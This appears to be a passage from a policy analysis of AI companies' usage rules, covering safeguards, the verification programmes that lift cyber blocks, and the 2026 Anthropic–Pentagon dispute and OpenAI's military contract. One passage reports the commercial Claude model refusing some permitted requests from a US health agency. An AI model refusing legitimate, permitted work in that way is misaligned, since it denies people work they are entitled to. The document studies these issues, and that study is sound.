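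The November revision added six kinds of physical action, such as steering a vehicle where people may be present or adjusting a drug dose. When hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the limits on its speed, force or dose must come from a controller that does not depend on the model.

The high-risk conditions apply only to areas that the policy lists. In 2024 the list included automated news, meaning content that a customer generates automatically and publishes. Rijo reports that the November text drops this category. The high-risk rules therefore now allow a publisher to run articles that no editor has read, though the ban on disinformation still applies.

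Anthropic then excludes some cases from the high-risk category. It describes one set of exclusions as "non-exhaustive examples", so a customer with a similar case can argue by analogy. These examples include general information about the law or a disease, internal drafting, and carrying out a decision that a person has already made. The exclusion for favourable decisions has no such wording and lists four: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. For these, a customer may skip the human review if the recommendation is wholly favourable to the individual.

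A bank that wants Claude to approve loans without review can't use that exclusion, because credit isn't one of the four it lists. Keeping the list closed is sensible because a loan can ruin a borrower who cannot repay, while a paid claim rarely hurts the person who receives it. An open-ended exclusion for "good news" would have let the bank decide whether a loan counts.

### Three uses that Anthropic did not list

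Anthropic's usage policy has no heading for climate intervention. If a start-up asks Claude to plan a balloon flight that will release reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the climate, the weapons section does not seem to apply. That section mentions "dangerous materials", and sulphur dioxide, a common candidate for such schemes, is toxic, but the phrase appears beside "weapons" and "explosives", and the start-up is making neither. The clause on illegal activity prohibits the plan if the start-up's own jurisdiction bans such releases. Otherwise the policy allows it, apparently even if the particles drift over a country that bans them, because the clause refers to the law in "your jurisdiction".

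The start-up's lawyers decide, at least at first, whether the policy permits this use. If Claude also steers the balloon, the rules on physical actions apply and a qualified person must be able to take over. If Anthropic dislikes the project, it can either interpret one of the usage policy's fifteen headings broadly enough to cover it or amend the policy. It promises to amend the policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks".

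The second case is a private charity that lets Claude decide which families receive hardship grants. The policy's entry on public benefits covers eligibility for "government benefits, assistance, or essential services". If "government" describes all three nouns, the entry does not cover the charity, and no person needs to review Claude's decisions or tell the families about them. If it describes only "benefits", the charity's grants count as "assistance" and both requirements apply. The entry's title refers to public benefits and services, which favours the first reading, but the aim of protecting people's finances favours the second.

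Courts use a canon to decide which words a modifier attaches to, but it didn't seem to affect how ordinary readers understood the texts in Chen's experiment. The charity's staff will probably pick a reading without noticing that they had a choice. Anthropic will find out only if its monitoring flags the account or a rejected family complains.

In the third case, volunteers in a mountain rescue team want Claude to search phone and fitness-app records for a missing hiker. The surveillance section forbids tracking a person's location without consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". The hiker cannot consent, and the exceptions do not mention rescue. Read literally, the policy prohibits the search. The 2024 version expressly allowed police to analyse data to find missing persons. That use now falls under the ban, and the old exception never applied to volunteers.

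Anthropic seems very unlikely to suspend a rescue team, but the team would be relying on Anthropic's good sense rather than its rules. A sheriff's office looking for the same hiker could seek a contract. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The prohibitions are otherwise fixed, and only governments can seek this approval.

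The tailoring clause was already in the June 2024 text. That month Anthropic announced an exception that let selected US agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as detecting covert influence campaigns or warning of military action. Its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. The public policy doesn't list the customers with tailored terms or describe what those terms allow. The Pentagon later had its own usage policy.

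### Blocked requests and excluded countries

Some cybersecurity work is default-permit under Anthropic's usage policy but default-deny in its software. Anthropic's newer models have real-time safeguards that block some security work, and under the policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, the policy's carve-out for security research covers a tester who has the owner's permission to attack a network, but Claude may refuse to help until Anthropic has admitted the tester to its Cyber Verification Program.

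Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes three tiers of access for recent models. Customers can review code, patch known flaws and triage alerts without the programme, but they may need it to validate exploits or run authorised penetration tests. Organisations that use the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while individuals can get only the "Defense" tier. Applicants must give details of the organisation and the person applying, describe the work, and attest to the security controls that the tier requires.

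According to Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, Anthropic can lift blocks for approved users on work with a clear defensive purpose, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test a system. Even for these users, it does not adjust the blocks on activities with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk.

The safeguards come closer than a written policy can to what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, because software can check a request before the model answers it. But the software has no access to the contract that authorises a penetration test, so it blocks some honest testers along with the criminals. The verification programme is meant to distinguish the two groups. The policy also names a Life Sciences Verification Program, with its own eligibility criteria, for a field in which a vaccine laboratory and a weapons maker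 can use the same protocol.

Geographic access is also default-deny. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* require customers to comply with a Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries and regions where Anthropic offers its products. A country that is not on the list has no access, whatever the intended use. This is about the easiest kind of default-deny list to maintain, because there are only a couple of hundred countries and Anthropic can consider each one, whereas nobody could draw up a complete list of acceptable uses.

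A list of supported countries left a gap, because a company from an unsupported country could open a subsidiary in a supported one. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* closes this gap by extending the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of unsupported jurisdictions, such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. A firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder falls below that threshold but could still be banned if the shareholder runs it. Anthropic was partly worried that such companies would advance their own AI through "distillation", which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

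### OpenAI's approval gate and its right to refuse

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, are much shorter than Anthropic's and leave more to OpenAI's discretion. Like Anthropic's, they list what customers may not do and allow the rest. But OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", even if the customer has broken no rule. A customer may therefore start an unlisted use without asking and continue until OpenAI objects.

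Under these terms, OpenAI could stop the climate start-up if it reasonably believed the use was dangerous, whereas Anthropic would have to find a listed category of prohibited use that covered it. The start-up could appeal, but to OpenAI itself. This discretion protects well against harms nobody foresaw, but it is less helpful to a business deciding whether to build a product on the model, because the list of prohibitions won't tell it whether OpenAI could still block the product.

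OpenAI's policy also treats the charity differently. It bans automating high-stakes actions without human review. The ban covers any action with serious consequences for someone's safety, legal rights or ability to get essential services, "in areas such as" housing, credit and government services. The phrase "such as" makes the list illustrative, so a decision on a family's hardship grant is very likely covered. The rescue team would face a rule against monitoring private information without authorisation, as it would under Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI can grant "specific partners" exceptions to some of its restrictions and doesn't limit these to governments, so the volunteers could at least apply for one.

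OpenAI reverses the default for one group of uses. Customers may not use its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so an agency with permission to translate intercepted messages would need a new approval to use the model for anything else. The word "purposes" makes some cases unclear. For example, a police force that wants help with its holiday rota may or may not have a law enforcement purpose, so it would be safer to ask OpenAI.

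Under its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement and accountability, or uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. It judges other national security uses case by case. The principles do not "categorically exclude" intelligence operations, investigations or offensive military operations. They also do not rule out work on targeting, although systems that automate substantial parts of it "require heightened scrutiny".

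OpenAI expects those judgements to accumulate into "case law", as in a common law system. The comparison is generous, because common law courts publish their reasons and the losing side can cite earlier decisions to challenge those reasons. OpenAI undertakes to share its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. An agency whose request fails may therefore have no way to learn that a similar request succeeded.

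OpenAI also requires prior approval for intermediaries, meaning services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications that use its technology. This is presumably because OpenAI has never dealt with a reseller's customers. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing agreements continue to apply, "including any express permissions". A customer with an express permission in its contract therefore keeps it when the public rules become stricter.

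### How the defaults changed

OpenAI began with something close to default-deny for developers, who submitted their applications for review. The changelog at the end of its current policy mentions case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and a list of "almost always approved" uses in November 2021. On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting, as long as they complied with its policies. On 9 November 2022, it stopped requiring them to register and said it would monitor for violations using automated and manual methods.

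Within about two weeks, the approval gate became a notification and then disappeared. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and it probably could not have reviewed in advance what so many people and developers went on to do. By the following year, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) described enforcement that starts when the company discovers a problem and asks the customer to make changes. The gates of November 2026 bring back prior review for a few kinds of customer that OpenAI considers risky enough to justify the work.

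OpenAI's rules for military customers went through more stages. Until January 2024, its list of prohibited uses included "military and warfare". The revision of 10 January removed those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The policy no longer mentioned military work without weapons, and so allowed it by default. In that day's changelog entry, OpenAI wrote only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer" and to give more guidance for particular services. It later described the work it had in mind, including a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help defenders protect critical networks. Such a project would have been forbidden in 2023 and allowed without special permission in early 2024, and it would now need approval under the policy's national security provision.

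In February 2025, Google deleted from its AI Principles a list of applications it would not pursue. The list dated from 2018 and included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The change concerned Google's own conduct more than its customers'. Google kept general commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights, and to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks. An employee who objects to a weapons contract can no longer point to a line that forbids it and has to argue about benefits and risks instead, with Google's management deciding the matter.

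Google's separate policy for customers is a default-permit list of prohibited uses of generative AI. Google may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models also lists prohibited uses, including military ones, but in November 2024 Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors. Meta has less power than the other companies over both listed and unlisted uses, because it cannot see what people do with a model they run on their own computers.

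### Why companies narrowed their blanket bans

Anthropic's 2024 usage policy prohibited customers from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and banned all lobbying. Taken literally, this covered a student's essay in favour of a carbon tax. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) defended the original ban as appropriate when nobody knew how AI-written content would affect democracy, but said users had reported that it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the policy prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive or that involved voter and campaign targeting.

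Rijo and Cornelißen (2026, *Claudes neue Usage Policy*) both report that the November 2026 version goes further and removes the ban on personalised targeting. A campaign may now have Claude write each voter a different letter based on what the campaign knows about them. The letters must be truthful, and the campaign may not send them at scale while concealing that a machine wrote them. Privacy law may add further limits. OpenAI still bans all political campaigning and lobbying, so whether a campaign can do this depends on which supplier it chooses.

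The complaint about legitimate research is a fair criticism of the 2024 wording, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the rule on targeting, since a ban on using individual profiles to win votes doesn't stop anyone from writing an essay. Anthropic's figures on misuse don't settle whether dropping the rule was justified either. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week in October, when the targeting ban was still in force, contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. The low figure might mean that few people want to misuse Claude in this way, or that the rules and safeguards were deterring them.

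Anthropic has also expanded its lists of prohibited uses in response to misuse it has seen. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already prohibited this, but in separate provisions on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic gathered these rules into a new section that covers both political and commercial deception. A new kind of deceptive scheme is less likely to be left out under this broader heading than under several narrower ones.

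Anthropic describes most of the November changes as clarifications. Cornelißen warns product teams not to take too much comfort from this, because a customer or legal department can hold them to a rule once it is written down. Another reason for caution is that a clarification can change a default without changing any example. The 2024 policy banned every official law enforcement application except back-office work and data analysis for finding missing persons and related purposes. Anthropic simplified this wording in 2025, saying that the exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses were permitted and that the update did not change what was allowed.

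The current policy prohibits only certain police uses: decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge; various kinds of surveillance; and any law enforcement application that impairs people's liberty or rights. Suppose a detective wants Claude to translate an interview with a willing witness. That is hard to call back-office work, so the 2024 policy prohibited it unless Anthropic read the back-office exception broadly. The current policy allows it because translating an interview is neither a decision about a suspect nor surveillance. Anthropic may have allowed such uses under the 2024 policy too, but a police force with only the text to go by would have concluded that they were prohibited.

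## Government contracts and the "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic's public usage policy allows looser terms for some government customers. Its terms for the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War in official documents) led to a public quarrel and two lawsuits in 2026. Those terms already allowed any use they did not mention. Anthropic and the department disagreed about whether a supplier may forbid lawful uses and who decides doubtful cases.

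### Two bans that Anthropic could not enforce

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of other companies, which accepted a usage policy specific to Pentagon work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the two lawsuits. By January 2026 the policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might pick out a target, judge that it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike.

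The policy was default-permit, so an officer who wanted Claude to find weak points in a foreign network didn't have to ask Anthropic first, although the public policy forbids ordinary customers from hacking.

The two bans depended on the Pentagon's good faith. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring software could not block anything. In practice, therefore, Pentagon staff had most of the say over what the bans meant. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

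Claude's training is a separate restraint, because the model can refuse tasks that the contract allows. In 2025 the commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The refusals were unrelated to the two bans, but the government's lawyers later cited them repeatedly.

For more than a year the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security problem. While the bans were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

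### The July 2025 agreements

Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements of the same maximum value that month. The Intercept sued for the documents on all four agreements and published its findings in September 2026, after the government released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That description seems to cover almost any military use of AI.

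Under the agreements, the companies also had a large advisory role. They were to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, run simulations of real-world scenarios with its staff, and forecast the risks of their own future models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better.

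The Pentagon had thus agreed to pay Anthropic for advice about what the company's models could not safely do, but it could ignore that advice. A usage ban would bind the Pentagon even when its officials disagreed with Anthropic. In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic wanted two of its warnings to be binding.

### How the Pentagon changed the terms

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts from December until early March.

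On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy. Under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The memorandum made no obvious allowance for suppliers that prohibit a few specific uses.

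An "any lawful use" clause is also default-permit, but its prohibitions are those set by law. The Pentagon may therefore use AI in ways that no legislator has considered, until Congress restricts them by statute.

"Lawful" covers fewer actions for a government agency than for a private customer, because an agency needs legal authority to act. Lin relied on a statute under which federal agencies may impose sanctions or issue orders only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". That is a default-deny rule, and a strict reader could find some uses of AI unlawful because nobody had authorised them. The rule probably excludes few military uses in practice, since Congress tends to grant military powers in broad terms and the Pentagon's lawyers are the first to interpret them. A supplier that can't see how the military uses its model would also find it hard to challenge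 a use as illegal.

The two sides also discussed an approval gate. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the bans. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control beyond the usage policy.

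A ban with no exceptions would have kept Anthropic out of military operations entirely, because the military would have had no exceptions to request. Allowing exceptions made the ban more flexible, but it meant the military might need Anthropic's approval in the middle of an operation. The parties could have met part of the Pentagon's objection by naming someone inside the government to approve exceptions, such as a senior official or an inspector general, though Anthropic would then have had to trust that person to refuse requests when necessary.

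On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth's two threats conflicted, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

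### Arguments about who should decide

The Pentagon holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in March. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is strong. Voters can remove a government, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but they have no comparable power over a company's executives.

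In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with the technology.

One incident from the dispute supports Thayer's point. An Anthropic executive raised a question with a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael thought the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Yet Michael cited the question as one reason for treating Anthropic as a threat. It isn't clear whether the executive had asked about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the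 use. Even so, a short list of bans can make people hesitate over uses that fall outside it.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. On surveillance, it told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported the legal point in a court brief, arguing that current law does not adequately protect people from AI tools that search the immense datasets of sensitive information that the Pentagon and other agencies hold. Legislators who allowed an agency to hold records may have assumed that no staff could read them all.

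On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits reflected how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise.

The reliability argument is easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's authority, because it resembles a manufacturer's warning about the limits of a machine. But it is also the argument the Pentagon can best check for itself, since the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for operations. The warning may also go out of date. At the appeal court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", as Axios' *Government doubles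 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. If uses are banned because a model isn't ready for them, someone has to decide when it has become ready, and neither side wanted the other to make that decision.

The argument about surveillance law doesn't weaken as models improve; if anything, a more capable model makes the gap in the law more serious. But this argument is more exposed to the democratic objection, because Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to follow a rule that Congress had not passed. Anthropic's best answer is that declining to sell a product for one purpose is different from legislating. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from.

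"Veto" overstates the power Anthropic had, as long as the Pentagon could do what it planned with another company's model. The word would be fairer if the Pentagon depended on a single supplier or if every supplier insisted on the same bans. The Pentagon's arguments are good reasons to decline Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but much weaker reasons for what it did next.

### Two designations and two courts

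On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so two courts reviewed largely the same dispute.

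The two statutes define the risk differently. 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the statute at issue before Lin, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt or manipulate its use. Both definitions contain a catch-all clause, but the second is wider. A company that openly limits what its product will do is hard to describe as an adversary engaged in sabotage, but easier to describe as a person who may "otherwise manipulate" the product, unless a court reads that phrase as covering only conduct that resembles sabotage.

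According to Anthropic (2026), Lin had blocked the first designation in March with a preliminary injunction, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing before acting. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott by contractors.

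The government's evidence was thin. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, supplied it instead. In the memorandum, he described Anthropic as hostile and the risk as unacceptable. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

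Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction, though she rejected one constitutional claim and the claims against several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She did not hold that the two bans were wise or that an "any lawful use" clause was illegal. The Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and it could keep requiring the clause and reject suppliers that refused it. The government could also still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

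The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation and declined in April to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential. On that view, the designation did not punish the company's opinions about AI, so the First Amendment claim failed. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports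 that the majority also said the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

The two courts also emphasised different aspects of Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin concentrated on Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models, which meant the company could not interfere during an operation. The D.C. Circuit concentrated on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users. Both descriptions are accurate, because a supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks and then have no access to it after delivery. Changing a clause in the contract does not change that training.

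That point supports the Pentagon's case for testing models carefully. It less clearly justifies excluding one supplier, because the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeal ruling. At the hearing she had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

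The appeal ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on its own list. Under Lin's reasoning, a company that refuses the clause risks losing the contract, but under the appeal court's it may also lose its place as a subcontractor to other defence firms. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

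The government kept working with Anthropic in the meantime. In April the company briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and later gave government partners access to it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was among the agencies that had begun deploying it.

### The agreements with other companies

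Soon after Anthropic refused to deploy its models on classified military networks without its two bans, Google, OpenAI and xAI reached follow-up agreements to deploy theirs there, The Intercept reports. Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in such contracts, so the new agreements presumably contain some version of it. Their other terms are unclear from the released documents.

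The Pentagon's amended contract with OpenAI, dated 27 February, has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it, so it could describe oversight by the company, by the Pentagon or by both. None of the documents released for Google or xAI has such a section. Those two companies may have accepted less oversight, or their equivalent documents may just be unreleased, since The Intercept was waiting for the government to produce the documents on their classified deployments.

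The three companies' earlier agreements contain the same promises of advice as Anthropic's. A Google engineer can therefore warn the Pentagon that a model is unfit for some task, and the Pentagon may well listen. If it doesn't, whether Google can prevent the use depends on contract terms the public has not seen.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the companies' announced limits, because Anthropic and OpenAI had signed contracts covering work on "autonomous systems" long before they talked about red lines. The contracts don't prove that either company broke its own rules, since "autonomous systems" can include supply drones that steer themselves, and Anthropic banned only lethal systems. Much depends on exact wording that outsiders cannot read, though OpenAI, unlike Google and xAI, has published part of its wording. OpenAI says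 its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, nearly the same two uses over which the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

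## What the OpenAI agreement with the Pentagon leaves to existing law

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI says the contract protects three "red lines": its models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI has published only a few sentences of the contract, and most of them forbid only what other laws or policies already forbid.

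### The published clauses

The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", which makes the contract default-permit. Use must also be consistent with "operational requirements" and with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, so the first condition hardly restricts it. The second might, but the published text doesn't name the protocols.

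Under the next sentence, which covers weapons, the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This condition incorporates existing rules by reference, so if none of them requires human control of a particular weapon, the ban doesn't cover it. The same sentence bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where "the same authorities" require a human's approval. The contract would therefore block a social credit system only if some law or policy already required a person to approve its decisions.

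Another sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This duty is close to free-standing because the contract states it directly. However, the contract attributes the duty to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023. The duty doesn't limit what a weapon may do once it has been tested.

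Three sentences deal with surveillance and policing:

- Intelligence activities that handle private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with two statutes, a presidential order on intelligence (Executive Order 12333) and certain Pentagon directives. All of these bind the Pentagon anyway.
- The Pentagon may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". This looks like a ban, but the last five words return the question to the laws just cited, and monitoring under almost any procedure is arguably not "unconstrained".
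- The Pentagon may not use the model for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other law. The rule is default-deny in form, but its carve-out covers everything the law allows.

Repeating existing law in a contract has some value, because an illegal use then also breaches the contract and gives OpenAI grounds to end it. But the repetition doesn't prohibit any use that the law allows.

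### A weapon that Directive 3000.09 allows

Suppose the Air Force wants OpenAI's model to direct drones that circle over an area for an hour, find enemy radar trucks and attack them, with no operator approving each strike. These drones fit the definition of an autonomous weapon in the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but the directive does not ban them. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point about the 2012 version and added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

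The directive requires the weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get more input from an operator.

Weapons like these drones also have to pass an approval gate twice. Before formal development, three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael's post) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes Michael's place and the three decide again. The directive exempts four groups from this senior review, though they still need ordinary approval:

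- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships by attacking incoming equipment, such as missiles;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

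If the drones pass both reviews, the contract's ban applies only if a rule "requires human control" of them. The directive calls for human judgment, and the reviewing officials have accepted that a commander can exercise enough of it by setting the hour, area and type of target, so the ban does not seem to apply. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticised the directive for leaving the "appropriate level" of judgment unclear. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, adds that the institution that decides what is appropriate also wants the weapon.

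The ban does restrict semi-autonomous weapons. The directive requires commanders to use each weapon as the department approved it, which for a semi-autonomous weapon means that an operator keeps control over the choice of targets. If the drones had been approved only on that basis, the contract would forbid OpenAI's model from choosing the trucks itself.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons. It would not require review of a model that selected and attacked enemy computer networks on its own, and the agreement's sentence on weapons would restrict that model only if some other rule required human control.

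### Data bought from brokers

The surveillance terms are hardest to apply to information the government buys. Suppose an office responsible for base security buys a year of phone-app and shopping records for everyone living near its bases, then asks the model to rank the residents by how likely they are to join a protest.

In an interview for *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that current US law allows agencies to buy such data and does not restrict AI analysis of it. He added that this analysis may in effect amount to mass surveillance. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main exception is certain phone location records, after a 2018 Supreme Court case. Astral Codex Ten also argues that AI removes the cost that used to deter such analysis, so a model could, for example, give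 each citizen a score for presumed loyalty.

The general permission in the February terms covers the ranking if the ranking is lawful. The first surveillance sentence doesn't apply if base security is not an "intelligence activity", and even if it does apply, buying the records may comply with every authority it cites. The second sentence is a stronger barrier, but the office could argue that openly sold records are not "private information". The February text probably allowed the project.

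OpenAI responded to this worry by saying that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. That reassurance depends on what officials mean by the term. Astral Codex Ten reports that the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" to mean searching its databases in bulk, which it says it doesn't do, and prefers words like "gathering" for building them.

### The amendment of 2 March

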